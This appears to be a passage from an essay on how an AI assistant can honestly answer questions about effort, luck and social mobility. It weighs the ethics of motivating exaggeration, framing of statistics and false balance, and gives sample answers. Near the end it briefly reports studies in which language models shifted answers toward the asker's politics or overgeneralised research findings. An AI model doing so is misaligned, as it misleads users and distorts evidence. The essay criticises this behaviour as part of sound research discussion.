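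Suppose an exaggerated answer persuades 100 people to take a course they would otherwise have skipped. Sixty end up $5,000 better off and 40 end up $5,000 worse off. The group gains $100,000 overall, which a utilitarian may think justifies the exaggeration. But the 40 risked their money on false odds, and they may blame themselves for the loss. Some of them would have kept their money if they had known the real odds. The exaggeration may also hurt other people if it leads readers to blame the poor more for their poverty.

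The case for withholding information is stronger when someone is in distress. A student who has just failed an exam and wants to drop out doesn't need to see mobility rates that evening. But an assistant can leave them for later without telling the student anything false, so this argument only supports changing the timing and emphasis of what it says.

### Choosing which true facts to lead with

Every answer leaves something out, so omission alone can't count as deception. The reason for the omission matters more. An assistant might lead with the return to effort because the user asked about evening classes, or because that fact will keep the user working. Either motive could produce the same wording, but the answers would differ if the most relevant fact were discouraging, such as evidence that a particular course rarely leads to a job.

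One way to apply Bok's advice is to ask whether the user would feel misled on learning what the assistant left out. If the worked example's figures were real, a student choosing classes would have no reason to complain on later learning that effort explained only 3% of the differences in income, since that doesn't affect the choice. But someone who asked why some people are poor would have good reason to complain if the assistant had given only the 22% gain from working harder.

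Encouraging an individual can also seem to conflict with describing a population. In the American tax records, 7.5% of children from the poorest fifth of families reach the richest fifth. A teacher with 40 such pupils could expect about three to get there. The teacher can truthfully tell each pupil that it is possible, but giving all 40 the stronger promise in Hayek's dilemma, that they will succeed if they really try, would probably mislead most of those who tried.

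An assistant can encourage people honestly by telling them how much effort improves their chances. If studying raises a pupil's chance of a good job from 20% to 30%, it may well be worth doing, even though the pupil will probably not get one. The assistant may also know relevant facts about the pupil that the population figure leaves out, such as excellent grades. Such facts are legitimate reasons to be more optimistic about that pupil than about the average pupil, but the wish to motivate them is not, because it isn't evidence about their chances.

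### How much evidence a discouraging claim needs

A subtler way to protect the belief is to demand stronger evidence for discouraging claims than for encouraging ones. Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements here, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. They need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

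Suppose that wrongly warning a student that a course won't pay off does four times as much harm as failing to warn them when it won't. If *p* is the probability that the course won't pay off, a warning has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − *p*), and silence has an expected harm of *p*. The warning is better only if *p* is above 80%. But if the student is about to borrow heavily for the course, failing to warn them might do four times as much harm as a wrong warning. In that case, the threshold falls to 20%.

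Inductive risk therefore doesn't favour encouragement in general. The right standard of evidence depends on the user's circumstances, which the assistant often doesn't know. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. An assistant can't avoid that problem entirely, but it can say how uncertain a finding is and let the student, who knows more about the stakes, decide whether to enrol.

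Heather Douglas, who revived the subject in 2000, later argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but are not themselves evidence for or against a claim. The evidence about long hours and pay is thin, so an assistant could reasonably hesitate to tell someone that overtime won't help their career, and should be just as hesitant to promise that it will. But the link between American parents' and children's income ranks rests on data from millions of families, so no plausible amount of discouragement would justify treating it as doubtful.

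Even a small difference between the standards for encouraging and discouraging claims can distort a user's view of the evidence. Suppose an assistant could draw on ten encouraging claims and ten discouraging ones, each 85% likely to be true. If it required 70% certainty for encouraging claims and 90% for discouraging ones, the user would read all the encouraging claims and none of the discouraging ones. Each decision might look like reasonable caution, but the user would get a one-sided account of evenly balanced evidence. If the assistant included all 20 claims and gave the uncertainty for each, the user could apply a stricter standard where they wanted to.

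### The opposite temptation

Some people want to weaken the belief in effort because they think it excuses injustice. A developer who shared the concerns of Sandel or the system justification theorists might train an assistant to dwell on luck and play down how much effort pays off. The argument has the same form as before: the belief does harm, a gloomier answer would weaken it, and the gain would outweigh the loss of accuracy.

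Understating the rewards of effort to build support for redistribution has the same weaknesses. If users were told that the assistant did this, they would discount what it said. The political benefit is also uncertain, since the pessimistic animations in the five-country study barely changed views on redistribution, and only on the left. The practice could also harm poorer students, whose motivation seems to suffer most from pessimism about mobility and whom the developer presumably wants to help.

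Correcting an exaggerated belief with accurate figures does pass these tests, whichever way the belief was exaggerated. If the belief in effort does excuse injustice, accurate figures on family background should help to show it.

Hayek and many people on the left disagree about whether the resulting inequality is unjust, which is a moral question. A developer who slanted the evidence, whether to fight injustice or to keep people content with unequal rewards, would be settling that question for the user.

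### When one assistant answers millions

Sidgwick's defence of deception depended on its being rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison of lying with celibacy. He thought both would be disastrous if everyone practised them, but society can openly permit celibacy because most people will still want to marry. It can't openly permit lying, because people would come to regard it as legitimate and their aversion to it would fade. A teacher who exaggerates to one desperate pupil might be a rare exception, but an assistant trained to exaggerate would do so in every similar conversation.

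Secrecy would also be hard to keep, because researchers can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times and compare its answers with the tax records. Sidgwick told utilitarians to consider how far their advice might reach people to whom it would be dangerous. A teacher can choose whom to encourage and when, and Hayek was writing about what to tell the young. But a widely used assistant gives similar answers to teenagers, employers and voters deciding what the poor are owed. An exaggeration that motivated a teenager could make a voter more likely to blame the poor.

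Slight discouragement adds up across millions of readers, which also strengthens the case for shading answers toward optimism. The harm from a mistaken policy of exaggeration, however, would add up in the same way. Teachers and parents make different mistakes, which partly offset one another, so a child who hears too much optimism from one may hear caution from another. But according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, all copies of a model share the same parameters, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

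Goldman thought that the case for controlling information depends partly on whether people can get it elsewhere. Jurors who never hear about a defendant's past during the trial can read about it afterward. If most people relied on a few assistants for questions about work and success, and those assistants all slanted the evidence the same way, users would have fewer chances to discover what was missing.

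## How to present the mixed evidence, with sample answers

A developer who decides not to slant answers about effort still has to decide how an assistant should word them. Researchers have tested several wording choices, but mostly on other topics, such as unemployment and vaccines, so applying their results to effort takes some inference.

### Stating uncertainty in numbers

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. To test this, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text reported an official estimate that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some participants read only that. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group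 read instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average ratings across the three topics, with higher scores meaning more uncertainty or more trust:

| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
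| Number and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust, while the vague sentence reduced trust in both the number and the writers. Across four experiments of this kind, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries.

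One experiment used immigration figures, which are more politically divisive. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. That is encouraging for questions about effort, where people on the left and right also start from different views.

An assistant should therefore give numbers when it can instead of saying "the research is mixed", but a range is not always enough. The official ranges mostly reflected the limits of a survey, whereas researchers disagree about the return to schooling because they use different methods. "Between 0 and 6%" would hide that the upper end has better support, so it is clearer to say that one analysis gives 5 or 6% and another gives 3% or less.

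Marking uncertainty in an AI's answers can also have side effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when it marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words). When it marked uncertainty about the relationships it described, they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. Some users may treat these markings as a substitute for checking.

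### False balance

False balance means giving unequal positions equal weight. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed each of 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. On one statement, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel standards for cars, and 2% disagreed. On another, 38% agreed that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

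Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side. On issues where nearly all the economists agreed, the paired comments made people think there was less agreement, even though they could see the exact percentages. The comments made little difference on the other issues.

Clearly stating where most experts stand helps. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which such a statement reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. But users may like false balance. In PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, a researcher reports that people of all kinds found a chatbot refreshingly balanced when it put mainstream and alternative views of climate change side by side. A developer who relied on approval ratings could therefore reward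 false balance.

An answer about effort should therefore present the return to schooling as disputed, but should not pair the American mobility figures with a claim that parents' income makes no difference. It should also name the researchers it cites. Phan and colleagues' list of biased techniques includes both false balance and phrases like "experts agree" that don't identify the experts.

### Claims that lose their limits

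"Hard work pays off" is what linguists call a generic, a general claim in the present tense without a word like "some" or "most". It could mean that hard work pays off for some people, for most or for everyone. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate research conclusions worded as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Overall, the participants judged that the generics applied to more people than the other wordings did.

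Laypeople interpreted generic statements more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader still. When asked how best to report a finding, 6% of people chose the generic statement, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time.

Models also tend to broaden claims when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Claude's summaries of research abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in how broadly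 they generalised.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation. These models are now old, and current ones may do better, but ChatGPT-5's preference for generics suggests the problem had not disappeared.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers make models report results in the past tense. Adding the place and date would help too. A model could say "In Britain, each extra year of school after the 1947 reform raised pay by about 3%" instead of "School raises pay", which sounds as if it applies everywhere. The return in Ireland was much larger. Readers in the 2026 study also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generic ones.

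### Three true figures from one table

Even an accurate statement can shift opinion through its framing. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* reports that language models' summaries of reviews changed the reviews' sentiment in 26.5% of cases. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the Yale sociologist Daniel Karell says that a chatbot's accurate answers about history can modestly influence people's opinions.

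The American mobility table shows how this could happen with effort. It covers people born between 1980 and 1985 to the poorest fifth of families. An assistant could truthfully report any of these figures:

- 8% reached the richest fifth.
- 33% stayed in the poorest fifth.
- 67% left the poorest fifth.

The 8% figure alone suggests a closed society that needs to spend more on equal opportunity. The 67% who leave suggest that the economy already gives poor children a way up, so the government can leave it alone. The 33% who stay are the same finding expressed the other way round, but that figure might persuade one reader that poor families need more help and another that existing programmes have failed.

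It is easier to judge the figures beside what would happen if parents' income made no difference:

| Out of 100 children from the poorest fifth | Poorest fifth | Middle three fifths | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 33 | 59 | 8 |
| If parents' income made no difference | 20 | 60 | 20 |

If parents' income made no difference, 80% of poor children would have left the bottom fifth and only 20% would have reached the top fifth. Compared with those figures, 67% looks less impressive and 8% looks less hopeless. Almost the expected number end up in the middle three fifths, though more of them in the lower part than the upper. The largest gaps are at the two ends, where, of every 100 poor children, 13 more than expected stay in the bottom fifth and 12 fewer than expected reach the top.

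A reader also needs to know that these are ranks, not amounts of money, and that nobody measured effort.

### Sample answers

Suppose a student from a poor family asks whether there is any point in working hard. An assistant could reply:

> Yes, there probably is. Extra effort usually improves a person's prospects, though nobody knows exactly how much. The best evidence comes from cases where governments made teenagers stay in school longer. Each extra year raised their later pay by about 5 or 6% on average, according to Crawfurd's 2026 analysis, but Clark and Nielsen, using the same set of studies, put it at 3% or less. Starting out poor does make things harder. Among Americans born between 1980 and 1985 to the poorest fifth of families, 67% had left the poorest fifth as young adults. If parents' income made no difference, 80% would have. Are you deciding about something, such as a course?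 If you tell me where you live, I can help you compare its cost with what people earn afterwards.

The student's choice depends mainly on the return to effort, so the answer starts there. "Probably" and "usually" keep the "yes" from sounding like a promise. The answer gives the chance of leaving the poorest fifth because the student didn't ask about getting rich. A student who did should get the 8% figure. The 80% figure shows that the odds are still unequal.

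Another user asks whether the poor are poor because they don't work:

> Some are, but being out of work isn't the same as not trying. Many poor people are children, or are retired, ill or looking after someone, and many others have jobs that pay badly. Circumstances also affect what people earn. In an American experiment in the 1990s, a lottery decided which families in public housing got help moving to areas with less poverty. Children who moved before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than they would have otherwise. Because the selection was random, differences in ambition can't explain the gain. Tax records don't show how hard anyone works, so they can't settle whether poor people try less than others. People who accept all these facts still disagree about the moral question of what society owes those who could work but don't.

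A flat "no" would be wrong, since some people are poor because they have no job, and the user might also hear it as a rebuke. The answer uses the housing lottery because a simple link between family background and income could also mean that poor parents pass on bad habits. An assistant with web search should also look up how many poor working-age adults in the user's country have jobs, and give the year of the figure.

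A third user asks whether the American dream is dead:

> No, but one part of it is much weaker than it used to be. About 90% of Americans born in 1940 had a higher household income at 30 than their parents had at that age, after inflation. About 50% of those born in the 1980s did. Economists disagree about how to adjust for inflation and smaller households, so the 50% could be somewhat too low, but the fall is large either way. Poor children can still rise, but the odds are against them. Out of every 100 Americans born between 1980 and 1985 to the poorest fifth of families, about 8 reached the richest fifth and 33 stayed in the poorest. If parents' income made no difference, both numbers would be 20. If the dream means that hard work helps, that is usually true, though nobody knows exactly how much it helps.

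People use "the American dream" to mean at least three of the five claims, so the answer covers them one at a time. Its opening "no" is open to challenge. Someone who thinks the dream requires most people to out-earn their parents could conclude from the 50% figure, which the answer includes, that the dream is dead or nearly so.

Requests for essays are different because the user has asked for one side, perhaps because a teacher assigned it. For an essay arguing that success is mostly luck, the assistant could begin:

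> Success is mostly luck, though hard work improves people's odds. The odds people start with depend on who their parents are and when they were born, which nobody chooses. Americans born in the early 1980s to the richest fifth of families were almost five times as likely to reach the richest fifth as those born to the poorest. Canadian men who left college in a typical recession between 1976 and 1995 earned about 9% less at first and took about ten years to catch up. Even good work needs luck. In a 2006 experiment, the same song could do well with one group of listeners and badly with another.

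For the opposite essay:

> Success is mostly the result of hard work. Parents matter, but among Americans born in the early 1980s, parents' income rank accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their children's, which leaves plenty of room for other influences, including effort. Studying is work, and each extra year of school has raised pay by about 5 or 6% on average. Luck can turn a good song into a hit, but in a 2006 experiment the best songs rarely did very badly. Young American scientists who kept going after narrowly missing a grant later wrote more highly cited papers than those who narrowly won one. Luck affects how far effort takes people, but few make a fortune without effort.

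The assistant should add the same note after either essay:

> This essay argues one side. No study has measured how much of success comes from luck and how much from effort, so "mostly" is the least supported word in it. I can add the main objections if you need them.

The two essays differ in emphasis, but their facts don't conflict, and both use the song experiment. They also differ over what counts as luck, since the first includes family background. Giving them equal length is reasonable because nobody has measured the split between effort and luck. If a user wanted an essay arguing that parents' income makes no difference, the note would have to say that the income records contradict that claim.

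Finally, a user says that they are a Republican and asks whether the assistant thinks hard work pays off:

> Yes, I think effort usually pays off, though nobody knows exactly how much. Family background also makes a large difference. Americans born in the early 1980s to the richest fifth of families were almost five times as likely to reach the richest fifth as those born to the poorest fifth. Whether people deserve what they earn is a separate question, which depends on whether you think pay should reward effort, reward results or follow rules everyone accepted. I don't take a side, but I can give the strongest case for each view.

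A Democrat should get the same answer, word for word. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved towards the politics of whoever was asking, but a model can also do the opposite. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus when users expressed scepticism. If an assistant did this when asked whether effort pays off, a doubtful user would get a more forceful answer than the evidence justified.

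### Objections

The sample answers directly answer each factual question and then add figures. Some users will still find them evasive. That complaint would be fair if an assistant only said "it's complicated", and the experiments on uncertainty suggest that people would trust such an answer less. The sample answers don't take a side on what people deserve, which will disappoint anyone who wants moral advice. But an assistant that gave its own view would be pressing one answer to a moral question on millions of people who disagree about it.

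The answers are also long for a casual question. An assistant could fit the main points into the 30 words that The Washington Post allowed: "Usually, though nobody knows how much. Family background matters too. Rich American children are almost five times as likely as poor ones to end up rich." This version is accurate enough for a quick reply, but it omits the dates and the definition of "rich", and it states a finding about one generation as a general fact. The longer answers start with a direct reply partly because many people will stop reading there.

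Extra detail may not make an answer much harder to follow. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service website. Others read a longer version that also covered side effects, uncertainties and common misunderstandings. Those who read the longer version found it slightly more effort to read but did not report understanding it less.

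Accurate answers could also discourage people. In the vaccine experiment, the balanced message did not make people less willing to get vaccinated, and people who doubted the vaccines trusted it more than the persuasive one. But in a second experiment, about nuclear power, the persuasive message led to stronger support than the balanced one, even though people trusted it less. A pep talk might therefore persuade more students to enrol than the sample answer would, and a developer who wants honest answers has to accept that risk.

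Being honest about uncertainty may help preserve trust when things go badly. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had heard about the uncertainty from the start. Likewise, a student who works hard and still fails may keep more trust in an assistant that said effort would probably pay off than in one that promised it would.

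The hardest objection to answer is that this approach is political. The sample answers compare poor children's chances with what they would be if parents' income made no difference. Strain, who argues that nobody knows how much relative mobility is right, could object that this treats equal chances as the goal. An assistant can explain that the comparison is only a reference point, but some readers will still take it as a target. Someone who thinks it is plainly unjust for birth to affect income could object from the other side that treating what people deserve as an open question makes the injustice look debatable.

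Both objections are partly right, because any answer has to put some figure first and compare it with something. A developer can reduce the problem by having the assistant explain what each figure measures and include the measure the other side prefers, as the answer about the American dream does with absolute and relative mobility.
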